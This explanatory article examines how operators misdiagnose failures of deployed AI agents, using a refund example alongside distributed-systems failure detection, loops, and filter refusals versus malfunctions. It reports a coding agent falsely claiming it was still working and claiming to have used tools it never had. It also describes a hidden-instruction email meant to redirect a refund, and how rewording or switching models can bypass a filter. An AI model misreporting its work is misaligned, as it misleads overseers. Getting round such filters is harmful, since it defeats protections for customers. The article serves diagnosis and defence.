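# How operators misdiagnose failures in deployed AI agent systems

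## Agents, their operators and ambiguous symptoms

An AI agent is a system built around a language model, or another kind of AI, that takes actions as well as answering questions. It might run code, look up records, send messages, move money or steer a car, and it chooses each step based on the result of the last. An agent's operators are the people responsible for it while it runs. When an agent fails, they usually see a symptom, such as a screen that has stopped changing, an empty reply, an alert or a falling success rate, rather than the fault that caused it. Several faults can produce the same symptom but call for opposite responses. An operator misdiagnoses a failure by attributing its symptom to the wrong fault.

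In an example with invented figures, a shop's customer-service agent is told to refund a customer €200 and report back once it has paid. After 120 seconds, it has reported nothing. Out of 1,000 such jobs, 950 have finished by this point and 50 are silent. The 50 look identical on the screen.

| What has happened | Silent jobs | Right response |
|---|---|---|
| The agent is still working | 30 | Wait |
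| The agent crashed before paying | 8 | Restart the job |
| The agent crashed after paying but before reporting | 7 | Do not pay again; record the payment and tell the customer |
| A safety filter blocked the refund | 5 | Do not retry; find out why, and let a person decide |

Restarting all 50 would rescue 8 refunds but pay 7 customers twice. It would also assign a second agent to 30 refunds that were going fine and resend 5 requests that a filter had blocked. Waiting on all 50 would be right for the 30 but would do nothing for the other 20.

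California's utilities regulator counts a "stoppage event" whenever a driverless taxi stands still for 120 seconds or more and cannot proceed without outside help. In a filing to that regulator, the robotaxi company Waymo (2026) reported 1,593 such stops on 20 December 2025, when a power cut hit nearly a third of San Francisco and many traffic lights went dark. Some cars were waiting for a remote worker to confirm that they could cross a junction where the lights were out. Others were stuck in congestion or behind another stationary vehicle. More than 96% eventually drove on by themselves, and staff retrieved the rest. Waymo added that unless an expert reviews each stop, nobody can be certain whether the car needed the help it got. The company had an interest in saying so, since it was answering questions about blocked streets, but operators cannot tell why a car stopped from a log that records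 only how long it stood still.

### The parts of an agent system

A language model on its own produces text and cannot pay anyone. The harness is the software that turns it into an agent. *What makes a harness a harness* (2026) defines a harness by four elements: a loop that alternates reasoning, action and observation; an interface to tools; management of the context (the text the model receives at each step); and control mechanisms such as limits and checks. The tools themselves and the infrastructure that everything runs on surround these elements.

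In the refund job, the harness sends the model its instructions and the customer's record. The model requests a call to the payment tool, giving an amount and an account. The harness checks the request and passes it to the payment service, which pays the refund and returns a confirmation. The harness adds the confirmation to the context, the model writes that the refund is complete, and the harness ends the run.

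Any of those steps can go wrong. The model may give the wrong account, or stop before calling the tool. The harness may misread a valid request, or lose the confirmation when it shortens a long context. The payment service may make the payment but fail to deliver its reply. In the underlying infrastructure, a server may run out of memory or a password may expire. A safety filter, which screens requests or replies, can also stop the job, whether it runs at the model's provider or in the harness.

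Operators who assume that a failed agent means a bad model will often look in the wrong place for the cause. In *Characterizing Faults in Agentic AI*, Shah, Morovati and colleagues (2026) sampled 385 faults from 40 open-source agent projects and sorted them by component. They placed 155 in infrastructure and reliability, 86 in reasoning and control, 67 in context and memory, and 62 in tools and integration. These shares do not carry over directly to live operations, because 72 of the infrastructure faults concerned software dependencies and environments, and many of those stop a developer before the agent runs. But *From Failed Trajectories to Reliable LLM Agents* (2026) argues that failures in running agents, too, often stem not only from the model's reasoning but also from how the harness presents information, enables actions and records evidence.

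Some faults appear only when a particular model response meets a harness that handles it badly. *Understanding Agent-Reactive Bugs at the Model-Harness Boundary* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studied 255 of these bugs. One trigger was a tool call with an unexpected argument, and the symptom depended heavily on which layer caught the mistake. In LangChain, a framework for building agents, 11 of 12 such cases ended in a crash. In Google's Gemini-CLI, 13 of 29 became a retry loop, because that harness often returns the error to the model for another attempt. In CrewAI, another framework, 5 of 7 showed the user a raw error message.

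One symptom can also have several causes. *ProbeAgent* (Huang, Ma and colleagues, 2026), a framework for diagnosing failed runs, gives the example of a missing report. The computation may have been too hard, the agent may have finished it but stopped without saving, or the attempt to write the file may have failed. Each problem needs a different correction, but an empty folder doesn't show which one occurred.

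### Who the operators are and what they see

An on-call engineer looks after many agents at once, mostly through dashboards that show error rates, response times, counts of running jobs, and alerts when one of these crosses a limit. The silent refund appears there as one row marked "running". The engineer can usually open its trace, the step-by-step record of messages, tool calls and results, but first has to pick that row out from the rest. Monitoring designed for ordinary software helps only partly. *Agent System Operations* (Wang, Pei and colleagues, 2026) points out that such monitoring can flag abnormal patterns in a log but still miss a plan the model hallucinated, and that a process can end without its task having succeeded.

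A remote assistant has a narrower view, limited to the car's request and the images or data sent with it. According to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026), about 70 assistants were on duty at any time in February 2026 for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles, or one for every 43. They answer specific requests rather than watching the cars continuously, and the car may use or reject their advice. All seven companies that answered questions for *Remote Back Seat Operators*, by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, refused to disclose how often their cars need such help. Without that number, outsiders cannot work out how often the advice is wrong.

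The third kind of operator is a user supervising a task, typically a programmer working with a coding agent. The user sees a conversation, some commands going past and a progress indicator. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) describes how this supervision changes with experience in Claude Code, the company's coding agent. New users let the agent run without approving each action in roughly 20% of sessions, and experienced users in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupt more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. They have moved from checking each action to watching for signs of trouble, so they depend more on reading symptoms correctly. Claude sorted the reasons for interrupting and put 17% under "slow, hanging, or excessive", a category that includes both agents that need more time and agents that will never finish.

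### From fault to action

Engineers have long distinguished faults, errors and failures. In *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing*, Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues define a fault as the cause of an error, an error as a wrong state inside the system, and a failure as the service itself going wrong. One component's failure can be another's fault. For example, when the payment service fails to deliver its reply, that failure is a fault for the harness.

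When a person is involved, a fault produces a symptom, which the person reads and then acts on. In one of the 7 costly refund jobs, the agent crashes after paying (the fault), and the screen shows no message (the symptom). The engineer concludes that no money has gone out (the reading) and restarts the job (the action), so the customer receives €400.

Operators can also fail without misdiagnosing anything. If nobody notices the silent row, that is a missed detection, and a better explanation of the symptom would not have helped. If the engineer realises that the payment went through but clicks "restart" on the wrong row, the action was wrong even though the diagnosis was right. Research on nuclear control rooms supports separating these failures from misdiagnosis. In a review of the psychology literature, the US nuclear regulator, the NRC, treats detection, understanding, decision-making,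 action and teamwork as separate functions and looks for the causes of failure in each.

It can be hard to tell afterwards why an operator gave an agent a wrong answer. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report by the US transport accident investigator, describes one case. On 12 January 2026 a Waymo car without passengers stopped for a school bus in Austin, Texas, that had its red lights flashing and its stop arms out. The car sent a question to a remote assistant in Michigan, "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant replied "No", and the car drove past the bus. The record would show the same "No" whether the assistant overlooked the signals, saw and misjudged them, or simply chose the wrong answer.

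Markey's office also raised the possibility that the assistant was looking at outdated information. Waymo gives a median one-way delay of about 150 milliseconds for its American centres. That would hardly explain a wrong answer about a stationary bus, though the delay may have been longer that morning. The vehicle's software was also under suspicion. Waymo had updated it to prevent such violations, but most of the incidents behind a new federal investigation of 2,895 vehicles happened after the company said the update was complete, according to International Business Times' *Waymo's Driverless Cars Have a School Bus Problem* (2026).

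### Reading fifty silent jobs with Bayes' rule

An operator who cannot see the fault can still ask how probable each one is. Bayes' rule gives the answer. Take how common a cause is before anyone looks at the screen, multiply by how often that cause produces the symptom, and divide by how common the symptom is overall:

$$P(\text{cause} \mid \text{silence}) = \frac{P(\text{silence} \mid \text{cause}) \times P(\text{cause})}{P(\text{silence})}$$

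The vertical bar means "given". Of the 1,000 refund jobs, 7 crashed after paying, so the starting probability of that fault is 0.007. Such a job is always silent at 120 seconds, so the second factor is 1. Silence occurs in 50 of the 1,000 jobs, so its probability is 0.05. The result is 0.007 ÷ 0.05 = 0.14, the same as counting 7 jobs out of 50.

Only about 3% of the 980 healthy jobs (950 finished and 30 still working) are silent at 120 seconds, while every crashed job is silent. But there are so many healthy jobs that they account for 30 of the 50 silent ones, or 60%. The two kinds of crash together make up 30%. An operator who concludes that a silent job has probably crashed is confusing the probability of silence given a crash, which is 100%, with the probability of a crash given silence, which is 30%.

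These probabilities change with further evidence and with the starting rates. If the filter's log shows that it did not block this job, 45 possibilities remain. The chance that the agent is still working rises to 67%, that it crashed before paying to 18%, and that it crashed after paying to 16%. Now suppose that the payment service is down one day and 80 jobs in 1,000 crash before paying rather than 8, while the other faults and the number of slow jobs stay the same. Of the 122 jobs that are now silent, 66% crashed before paying. The engineer sees the same blank row as the day before, but the agent is probably no longer working.

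Operators rarely have such clean counts. To get them, someone must first establish the causes of past failures, which for Waymo's stops would mean an expert reviewing them one by one. The example also assumes that the 950 finished jobs succeeded. In Chen and colleagues' sample of 255 cases, 108 were silent errors, where the agent appeared to run normally but delivered a wrong result, and only 9 were hangs, the rarest symptom. Knowing the most probable cause is also not enough to choose an action, because paying twice may do far more harm than waiting another minute. Weighting each action's possible losses by their probabilities gives its expected loss.

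### Why agents are harder to read than ordinary software

Agents can hang, crash and charge customers twice, as ordinary programs can. One difference is how long a healthy run can take. In Anthropic's data from around January 2026, the median Claude Code turn lasted about 45 seconds, but one in a thousand lasted more than 45 minutes. If a refund form normally responds in two seconds, two minutes of silence is strong evidence of a fault. The same silence is much weaker evidence for an agent that may be reading a long correspondence first, because a healthy agent is more likely to be silent for that long. Distributed computing has a theory of failure detectors, components that judge from silence whether another component has crashed, and long, uneven run times make that judgment harder.

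Agents can also decline to do the work. A conventional program that lacks permission normally returns an error code for the missing permission. A model may decline in ordinary prose, and a filter may leave the reply empty. An empty reply can also result from a malfunction. Chen and colleagues describe a bug in which Gemini's model returned nothing, often after loading a large set of files, and the harness silently dropped the user's last request and carried on. A user who saw only the empty reply could not have told whether it was a malfunction or a refusal.

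An operator who treats an agent's account of its own work as evidence may end up further from finding the fault than one who has no output at all. A crashed program's error message may be cryptic, but an agent composes its account to fit the conversation. In one report that Chen and colleagues examined, Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, wrote that it was continuing and would return results once complete. Its turn had already ended, and it did no further work. In another, Codex said it had opened a browser's developer tools and inspected network traffic to verify its work, but the user had never given it access to those tools, and the harness had no record of the calls.

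Finally, agents leave effects outside the system that records their work. Anthropic estimated that only 0.8% of tool calls made through its public interface were irreversible, but that is still about 8,000 in its sample of nearly a million. Partnership on AI's *Prioritizing Real-Time Failure Detection in AI Agents* lists financial transactions, deleted data and sent messages among the actions that are hard to undo. Payment software has always had to handle lost confirmations, and one remedy is to make the payment request idempotent, so that sending it twice has the same effect as sending it once. An engineer can read a conventional program's code to see which steps come before and after the payment, but an agent chooses its steps as it runs. If a refund crashes at an unknown point, the engineer has to check the payment service's own records before restarting, because they are the reliable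 evidence of whether the money left.

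## How operators tell a slow agent from a crashed one

When a refund job goes silent, an engineer first has to judge whether the agent is still working on it. Researchers in distributed computing, the study of programs that run on separate machines and communicate by messages, have worked on this problem since the 1980s. Most of the theory below concerns programs that either follow their instructions or stop for good. Agents fail in other ways too, but their operators face the same basic difficulty, because they too can judge a remote program only by the messages that reach them.

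### Why silence cannot settle the question

If every healthy refund job reported within 90 seconds, 120 seconds of silence would prove that something had gone wrong. Without such a limit, a silent job may always be healthy and just need more time, so a longer silence makes it more likely that the job has crashed but never proves it.

*Impossibility of Distributed Consensus with One Faulty Process* (Fischer, Lynch and Paterson, 1985) shows how this uncertainty can prevent a group of processes from reaching agreement. The processes must all settle on the same value, 0 or 1, much as several databases must all record a refund or all discard it. The network in the model is more reliable than any real one, since it delivers every message correctly and exactly once. But a message can take any length of time, and a process can run at any speed. The processes also have no synchronised clocks, so they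 can't use timeouts. Under these conditions, no procedure can guarantee a decision if even one process may stop without warning.

The first of the proof's two steps shows that at least one starting point leaves the outcome open. If every starting point fixed the outcome in advance, some would lead to 0 and others to 1. They could be arranged in a line so that neighbours differ only in one process's initial vote, and somewhere along that line the outcome would change between two neighbours. But if the process whose vote differs stays silent, the others receive the same information in both cases and must decide the same way, so the outcome cannot have been fixed in advance for both.

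The second step shows that an unlucky order of deliveries can keep the decision open. Whenever the oldest waiting message would settle the decision, the network can deliver some other messages first, so that both outcomes remain possible even after the oldest one arrives. This can repeat forever, so the decision may never be made even though every message eventually arrives.

The theorem rules out a guarantee that covers every possible run. Its model assumes, rather than proves, that slow and dead processes always look alike. An operator often has evidence besides the agent's silence. If the operating system has recorded that the agent's process exited, the operator knows it is dead, however unpredictable the network is. The theorem also doesn't apply when there is a known limit on delays. Fischer and colleagues wrote that their result did not prevent solutions in practice, and suggested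 more realistic assumptions about timing or a weaker goal, such as reaching a decision with probability 1.

### Failure detectors and their mistakes

*Unreliable Failure Detectors for Reliable Distributed Systems* (Chandra and Toueg, 1996) examines how much a group of processes can still achieve when their failure detectors are sometimes wrong. In its model, each process has a failure detector that lists the processes it currently suspects of having crashed. The detector can add a healthy process by mistake and remove it later.

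Chandra and Toueg judged failure detectors by two properties, completeness and accuracy. Strong completeness means that every crashed process eventually stays on every working process's list of suspects. Strong accuracy means that no process is suspected before it crashes. Since strong accuracy is hard to achieve, they also defined weaker forms. One requires only that some working process is never suspected, and others allow wrong suspicions at first as long as they eventually stop.

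It is easy to catch every crash or to avoid mistaking slow agents for crashed ones, but hard to do both. An engineer who treats all 50 silent refund jobs as crashed will catch the 15 that did crash but be wrong about the other 35. One who never suspects a crash will raise no false alarms but will find none of the 15.

Timeouts are a practical compromise. Every process regularly sends a message saying that it is alive, and a process that hears nothing from another for too long adds it to a list of suspected crashes. If a late message then arrives, the first process takes the other off the list and allows it more time in future. If delays have no bound, these false suspicions might never stop, but Chandra and Toueg argued that in many practical systems they stop for long enough to get the work done.

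They also proved that processes can reach agreement despite an unlimited number of wrong suspicions, provided that a majority keep working and the detector meets weak versions of the two properties. If the detector fails to meet even those, the processes may never decide, but they will not decide on different values. A wrong suspicion can therefore delay the result but not corrupt it. A refund job lacks this protection unless someone builds it in, so restarting one on a wrong suspicion can pay the customer twice.

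Chandra and Toueg describe a blunter method used in Isis, an early system for distributed programs. If Isis wrongly suspected that a process had crashed, it forced the process to crash, so the suspicion became correct. An engineer who stops a silent agent before restarting its job does much the same. Stopping the agent prevents two agents from working on the same refund at once, but the first may already have sent the money.

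### What a longer timeout buys

Suppose that only 3 of the 30 slow refund jobs are still running at ten minutes.

| | At 120 seconds | At ten minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Still working | 30 | 3 |
| Crashed before paying | 8 | 8 |
| Crashed after paying | 7 | 7 |
| Blocked by a filter | 5 | 5 |
| All silent jobs | 50 | 23 |
| Share dead or blocked | 40% | 87% |

A ten-minute timeout would interrupt 3 healthy jobs per 1,000 instead of 30, but each of the 20 failed jobs would sit unattended for another eight minutes. That tradeoff may be acceptable for refunds but not for an agent controlling a machine.

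Waiting ten minutes instead of two makes the engineer much surer that a silent job has failed, but doesn't help them tell whether the payment went out. Of the 15 crashed jobs, 7 had already paid at both timeouts. Lengthening the timeout further would not help with this.

A timeout also goes out of date. According to Anthropic, the 99.9th percentile length of a Claude Code turn rose from under 25 minutes in October 2025 to 45 minutes in January 2026, while the median hardly changed. A 25-minute limit would have cut off fewer than one turn in a thousand in October, but more than one in a thousand by January. An engineer who watched only the median would have had no reason to raise the limit.

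### A graded level of suspicion

A timeout turns a steadily growing silence into a single yes or no. Hayashibara, Défago and colleagues (2004), in *The φ Accrual Failure Detector*, proposed reporting the suspicion itself, as a number that rises for as long as the silence lasts. The monitored process sends heartbeats, short messages at regular intervals that show it is running. The detector records the recent gaps between them and calculates

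$$\varphi(t_{\text{now}}) = -\log_{10} P_{\text{later}}(t_{\text{now}} - T_{\text{last}})$$

where $T_{\text{last}}$ is the time of the last heartbeat and $P_{\text{later}}(t)$ is the probability that the next one takes more than $t$ to arrive. The detector estimates that probability by fitting a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, to the recent gaps. A φ of 1 means that about 10% of gaps would last this long, a φ of 2 about 1%, and a φ of 3 about 0.1%.

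The scale adjusts to what is usual for the process. Suppose heartbeats arrive every 10 seconds on average and none has come for 17. If the gaps between heartbeats have a standard deviation of about 2 seconds, φ is 3.6 and something is probably wrong. If the standard deviation is 5 seconds, φ is only 1.1.

A graded value also lets people match the response to the strength of the evidence. Hayashibara and colleagues describe a master process that hands out jobs to workers. At a low φ, it stops sending new jobs to the quiet worker. At a moderate φ, it cancels that worker's unfinished jobs and gives them to others. It drops the worker and releases its resources only at a high φ. An operator who sees only "suspected" cannot tell which step is justified, because whoever chose the threshold has already made that decision. Akka, a widely used toolkit for distributed programs, includes a *PhiAccrualFailureDetector*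 that calculates the same φ but compares it with a configurable threshold to decide whether the process has failed.

Operators can easily read too much into φ because its formula leaves out how often processes crash. If they treat a refund job's final report as the awaited heartbeat, $P_{\text{later}}$ at 120 seconds is about 0.03 and φ is 1.5, yet 60% of the silent jobs are healthy. At ten minutes, φ is 2.5 and 3 of the 23 silent jobs are still healthy. Calculating the probability of a crash from φ requires Bayes' rule and the crash rate.

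The bell curve can also make long gaps seem rarer than they are. Hayashibara and colleagues sent nearly six million heartbeats from Switzerland to Japan over a week, about ten per second. Neither computer failed, yet the network once lost 1,093 heartbeats in a row, a silence of about two minutes. Single lost heartbeats kept causing wrong suspicions until the threshold reached 8 to 12. At a φ of 8, the formula puts the chance of such a gap at one in 100 million, but these gaps happened far more often. An operator could use φ to rank silent agents by how unusual their silence is, but agents' run times are also very uneven, so the operator should check any threshold against real runs.

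### Gray failure

A heartbeat shows only that some part of the system is still sending heartbeats. *Gray Failure* (Huang, Guo and colleagues, 2017) argues that major breakdowns in cloud services tend to come from subtle faults rather than from components that stop cleanly. A review of the paper, *Gray failure* (2017), quotes examples including severe slowdowns, random message loss and machines short of memory. In a 2024 talk under the same title, Li and Huang describe the key feature as "differential observability", meaning that the system's failure detectors may not notice problems that are affecting its users.

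The Paper Trail's *Gray Failures* (2020) gives an example in which an overwhelmed firewall has kept users' requests out of a data centre for an hour, while monitoring inside the data centre shows everything working. The monitoring results and the users' reports are both correct. An operator who trusts the monitoring will look for the fault on the users' side, and one who trusts the users may restart healthy servers.

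An agent's harness may be running normally while the model's provider is rejecting its requests, its budget has run out, or its task is waiting for a person. Gosmar, Coin and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Status Protocol (ASP)*, a draft standard for reporting what agents are doing, point out that probing the process reveals none of these conditions. They add that an exhausted quota can show up as poor answers rather than as a fault, which would lead an operator to blame the model. Their draft therefore records whether an agent is alive separately from whether its task is advancing. They justify this separation by reasoning about how agents work, and they present the protocol as a proposal for discussion.

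### Why a working agent can look hung

Long runs are normal for agents. Chang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) timed ten agent applications in *From LLM Inference to Agentic Workloads* and found runs lasting from seconds to several hours. Coding tasks in one application often took more than ten minutes. Within a single run, the same kind of model call could take 30 times as long on one step as on another, so an agent's recent pace is a poor guide to how long its next step should take.

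Some models reason for minutes before writing anything visible to the user. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (Joshi, 2026) observes that a model that is still reasoning then looks the same on screen as a provider that has stopped responding. Joshi built a harness called Crewroom and tested ten others by hand, so the evidence is one developer's experience rather than a survey. Some harnesses treat about 30 seconds of silence as a fault, which Joshi considers suitable only for models that do not reason silently. Allowing for models that reason for longer can mean waiting three to five minutes before trying to reconnect. When Joshi simulated a provider that never answered, one of Crewroom's output modes showed nothing for the first 300 seconds.

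A reply can also stall after it has started. Providers usually stream a reply in pieces, and a gap between pieces may come from a slow model, a broken connection, or a delay on the user's side. Joshi notes that when a harness is waiting for a slow recipient to accept its output, it can count that time as silence from the provider. The harness then times out and wrongly attributes the delay to the provider.

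Rate limits, which cap how much a customer may use a model in a given period, cause a different kind of pause. According to Joshi, an overloaded service, a short rate limit and a used-up weekly allowance can all produce the same status code. The harness should wait a few seconds after an overload and about a minute after a short limit, but if the weekly allowance is used up, it should stop until the allowance resets. If the harness retries in every case, an agent with no allowance left will look slow to the operator.

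Even a harness that displays its retries can mislead operators. When Joshi simulated an overload, Crewroom made three attempts in each of six rounds and stopped after about 260 seconds, although its screen had shown a ten-minute deadline. An operator relying on that deadline would have expected the agent to keep trying for more than five minutes after it had stopped.

An agent that seems stuck is often waiting for a tool. In *TraceLab* (2026), a study of coding agents' workloads, 70% of Claude's tool calls took less than a second. Only 4.9% took more than a minute, but these accounted for 92% of all the time spent in tools. So an operator who checks at a random moment while a tool is running will usually find a call that takes more than a minute.

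A tool's own timeout does not always show what happened. *RECEIPT* (2026) examined three months of Claude Code sessions by six developers. In 27 of 81 timeouts, the agent had written a loop to wait for other work, such as a software build, and the loop timed out before that work finished. Those timeouts showed that the agent had stopped waiting, but not whether the work had failed. In one of Joshi's tests, Crewroom reported that a command had timed out after three seconds, but the command kept running, completed its effect on the system and held up the agent for 45 seconds. If that command had been a payment, the customer would have received the money despite the reported timeout.

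Finally, the agent may be waiting for the operator. Many harnesses ask for approval before a risky action, and if the request is in a hidden window, the operator can't distinguish it from any other pause. Chang and colleagues found that sessions in real use often sit idle for minutes to hours between steps, neither finished nor computing. Waiting is the right response to a slow tool, but an agent that needs approval won't continue until it gets a response, so an operator should rule out an unseen request before waiting.

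### Why a failed agent can look busy

An agent that has stopped making progress may still produce many messages. The usual cause is a loop, in which the agent repeats the same actions. *When Agents Do Not Stop* (Hou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) defines an infinite agentic loop as a cycle that keeps triggering model calls, tool calls or other agents with no effective limit to end it.

One example comes from the open-source project Bisheng. Its code calls the model and, if the model requests a web search, adds the request to the conversation and calls the model again. This repeats for as long as the model's stop reason indicates a tool call. Nothing limits the number of rounds or the time, so only the model can end the loop. Each round looks like normal work, with a new search and a longer conversation.

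Hou and colleagues wrote a program to find such loops in source code and ran it on 6,549 agent repositories. It reported 74 loops, of which they confirmed 68, in 47 projects, fewer than 1% of the repositories. But the search covered only loops visible in the code, not agents that keep trying useless variations because of how the model behaves. Most frameworks let developers cap the number of steps, but the study found that developers may leave the cap out, set it badly or put it where it does not cover the loop.

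Error rates do not help operators tell a slow agent from one stuck in a loop, because every step in a loop can succeed. AWS's *Debugging production agents with Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Observability* demonstrates this with an agent told to calculate a percentage and "never give up" until it got exactly 25. The calculator tool kept returning values such as 24.954 and 25.049, so the agent called it 86 times with nearly identical inputs and used 266,900 tokens (the units of text that models process). The dashboard still showed an error rate of 0%. AWS built the case to advertise its monitoring product, so it isn't evidence of how common such loops are.

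AWS says the key sign of a loop is high token use without errors, and it contrasts the demonstration's average response time of 85 seconds with a normal one to five seconds. These measures suit a customer-service chat, but a coding agent working on a hard problem also runs for a long time, uses many tokens and may produce no errors.

Repeated tool calls are better evidence, but a working agent can also make them. In *RECEIPT*'s sessions, agents issued 2,910 commands that only checked whether a process was still running. An agent waiting for a long build may run the same check and get the same result dozens of times before succeeding. AWS recommends ending a run after three identical actions, which would stop the calculator loop early but would also stop an agent that was right to wait. To tell the two apart, the operator has to check what the agent is waiting for, because a running build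 can still finish, while a calculator that has given 86 wrong answers is unlikely to give a right one on the next attempt.

Operators also can't safely judge an agent's progress by how active it is. *SceneActBench* (2026), a test in which agents edit three-dimensional scenes, gives three example runs. One agent checked its work four times, stopped after 19 steps and found every movable object. Another stopped after eight steps without checking anything and got every direction wrong. The third checked its work the most, 13 times, but it also had 12 tool errors and reached the 80-step limit without finding any of the movable objects.

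Step limits end such runs, but often late. OpenHands, an open-source coding agent, allows 500 iterations per run by default, according to *The Unreliable Progress Bar* (2026). At ten seconds per iteration, a loop could continue for almost an hour and a half. OpenHands has a "stuck" status for agents that are looping or unable to proceed, but it also marks a run as finished whenever the model replies with text and no tool call. Under that rule, Codex's message that it was continuing, sent after its turn had ended, would cause the run to be marked as finished.

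Software trained on healthy runs can catch many loops sooner. In *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures*, Dubey (2026) trained a monitor only on such runs and then introduced loops into live agents. The monitor caught between 48% and 100% of the loops, depending on the test collection. But a monitor calibrated on one model and moved to another raised false alarms on 75% of healthy runs. Each agent system therefore needs its own learned baseline for what counts as unusual, as with φ.

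Dubey's monitors also missed runs that stopped silently partway through, because the agents' earlier steps looked normal. A five-line check caught all seven of these runs by testing whether the final step was empty or contained only a tool call.

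## Refusals mistaken for bugs, and bugs mistaken for refusals

An agent whose last step is empty may have broken down, or it may have been stopped on purpose. In the refund example, a safety filter had blocked 5 of the 50 silent jobs. An engineer who reads those as crashes will send the same requests again, and may keep changing them until they get past the filter. The opposite mistake is to blame an empty reply on an overcautious filter and reword the prompt, while a fault in the harness keeps producing empty replies.

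### Four kinds of deliberate stop

The model itself can refuse. It writes something like "I can't issue this refund" and ends its turn, which the harness treats as an ordinary finished answer. A classifier, a separate AI system that screens for misuse, can stop the model before or during its response. The provider's interface can reject a request before it reaches the model. The harness can also deny a permission. For example, when the model calls the payment tool, the harness can block the call and return an error message, which the model may report in its own words or try to work around.

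Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals* describes how the first three arrive from the company's Claude models. The table below adds the harness and pairs each stop with a malfunction an operator could confuse with it.

| What stops the agent | What arrives | Malfunction with a similar symptom |
|---|---|---|
| The model | Ordinary prose | The model reports in prose that a tool is broken |
| A classifier, before any output | An empty reply marked "refusal" | An empty reply marked as complete |
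| A classifier, partway through | Cut-off text marked "refusal" | Text cut off by a length limit |
| The provider's input check | A 400 error | A 400 error for a badly formed request |
| The harness | A tool error | A tool error caused by an expired password |

Refusals in prose are the hardest to count because often only the wording distinguishes them from other replies. A program that searches replies for "I can't" will also catch "I can't reach the payment service", and will miss refusals in which the model politely changes the subject. Anthropic's documentation is inconsistent about whether these refusals carry a marker. *Handle streaming refusals* describes them as standard text, but a billing guide for Claude Fable 5, a model released in June 2026, says they also carry the stop reason "refusal". Operators should check both the stop reason and the text.

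A permission can be denied without anyone deciding to deny it. OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks* advises developers whose agents can take sensitive security actions to review each tool call first and to "fail closed when review is unavailable", meaning that the harness should deny the action if it cannot reach the reviewer. That is the safe choice, but when the review service goes down, the operator sees a run of denials.

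### Refusals that count as successes

When a classifier stops Claude, the reply has HTTP status 200, the standard code for success. Anthropic warns that monitoring based only on error rates will miss these refusals. Results for requests sent in bulk also list refused requests as "succeeded". If the five blocked refunds had come back this way and the harness had passed them on as finished, the dashboard would have shown 955 successes instead of 950, even though five customers were still waiting for their money.

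After a refusal in Managed Agents, Anthropic's hosted agent service, the turn ends and the session goes idle. The stop reason can be "end_turn", the same value used for a normal ending, so an operator has to check a second field for details of the refusal. That field can also be empty.

Anthropic's *Stop reasons and fallback* reserves errors for requests that the system failed to process, and a classifier that blocks a request has worked as intended. If refusals returned an error code, many harnesses would also retry them automatically, and the same model would usually refuse again. However, without an error code, developers have to add their own check for refusals, and nothing alerts those who forget.

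In September 2025, Anthropic told developers that a refusal came with no message and that they would have to write their own. According to Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback*, the interface now returns a category and a short explanation. The categories are cyber harm, biological harm, help with developing competing AI models, attempts to extract the model's internal reasoning, and a general group for other harms. Some refusals fit none of these, and their category stays blank permanently, which an operator could mistake for a logging fault.

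The right response to a refusal depends on its category. Another Claude model can usually answer a request refused on cyber grounds, but when a request is refused for extracting reasoning, Anthropic recommends no other model and tells developers to change the prompt. Innocent designs can cause this second kind of refusal. For example, if a shop's harness asked the refund agent to fill in a "reasoning" field so that staff could audit its decisions, the harness might start getting empty responses. Asking for a short explanation of the decision instead should fix the problem.

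Content the operator didn't write sometimes triggers the classifiers. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models*, the classifiers check everything the model reads, including files, memory and search results. An engineer who looks only at the last message may find nothing objectionable and conclude that a classifier malfunctioned, when a customer's attachment triggered it.

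### The same event at other providers

OpenAI signals a block with the error code "cyber_policy". For customers whose data OpenAI does not retain, a single suspicious request can trigger this error, sometimes in the middle of a streamed answer. OpenAI may also suspend any customer's access to the model once suspicious activity passes a threshold. If the customer has not given each end user a separate identifier, the suspension can cover the whole organisation. Colleagues who did nothing unusual then get errors too, which looks like an outage. Retrying after a few seconds would help with an overload, but OpenAI refers to a seven-day period for these restrictions and directs customers who need access sooner to its support staff.

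Amazon Bedrock, the AWS service that offers models from several companies, has more specific labels. AWS's *MessageStopEvent* lists "guardrail_intervened" and "content_filtered" for deliberate stops, and "malformed_model_output" and "malformed_tool_use" for malfunctions. The list doesn't include "refusal", but an AWS example shows that customers who call Claude on Bedrock through Anthropic's message format do get that label, with a category and explanation. An alert that searches for "refusal" could therefore catch one agent's refusals but miss another's on the same cloud.

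Software between the provider and the operator can rename a refusal again. Inspect, a testing framework from the UK government's AI Security Institute, reports Claude's refusals under the stop reason "content_filter". Anyone comparing Inspect's logs with Anthropic's has to know that the two labels mean the same thing.

### Retrying, rewording and switching models

Retrying a refused request usually fails and can also lead to rate-limit errors. Every refused request to Claude counts against the customer's rate limits, so a harness that keeps retrying can exhaust them, and the operator may start investigating the rate-limit errors instead of the refusal. In some categories, Anthropic also charges for refused requests even if the model produced no output.

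Rewording a blocked request is harder to judge because it is sometimes the right thing to do. Anthropic acknowledges that harmless work can set off its classifiers and suggests editing a blocked message. But suppose the filter blocked a refund because the customer's email contained hidden instructions to send the money to a different account. An engineer who thinks the filter is malfunctioning might strip the request down to an amount and an account number. The refund would then go through because the engineer had removed the evidence that triggered the filter.

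Switching models can also defeat a safeguard. Developers often set up a harness to try another model when the first one fails, which makes sense if the first is overloaded. After a refusal, though, the same rule may pass the request to a model without the filter that blocked it. Anthropic recommends switching, but with restrictions that a general rule to try the next provider lacks. It sets safeguards according to each model's capabilities, its default routing chooses the fallback model by category, and some refusals get no fallback. The fallback responds only to a classifier's decision, while rate limits and server errors go back to the customer.

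Even an approved switch to a fallback model can confuse an operator later. The fallback model's first response includes a block that marks the switch. For about an hour afterwards, Anthropic may send requests in the same conversation straight to the fallback model, and those responses don't include the block. An engineer who notices weaker answers might suspect the prompt or the harness, although the response's "model" field would show which model wrote them. The switch can also look like slowness, because a streamed reply doesn't begin until the refused attempt has ended and the second has started.

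### Malfunctions that look like refusals

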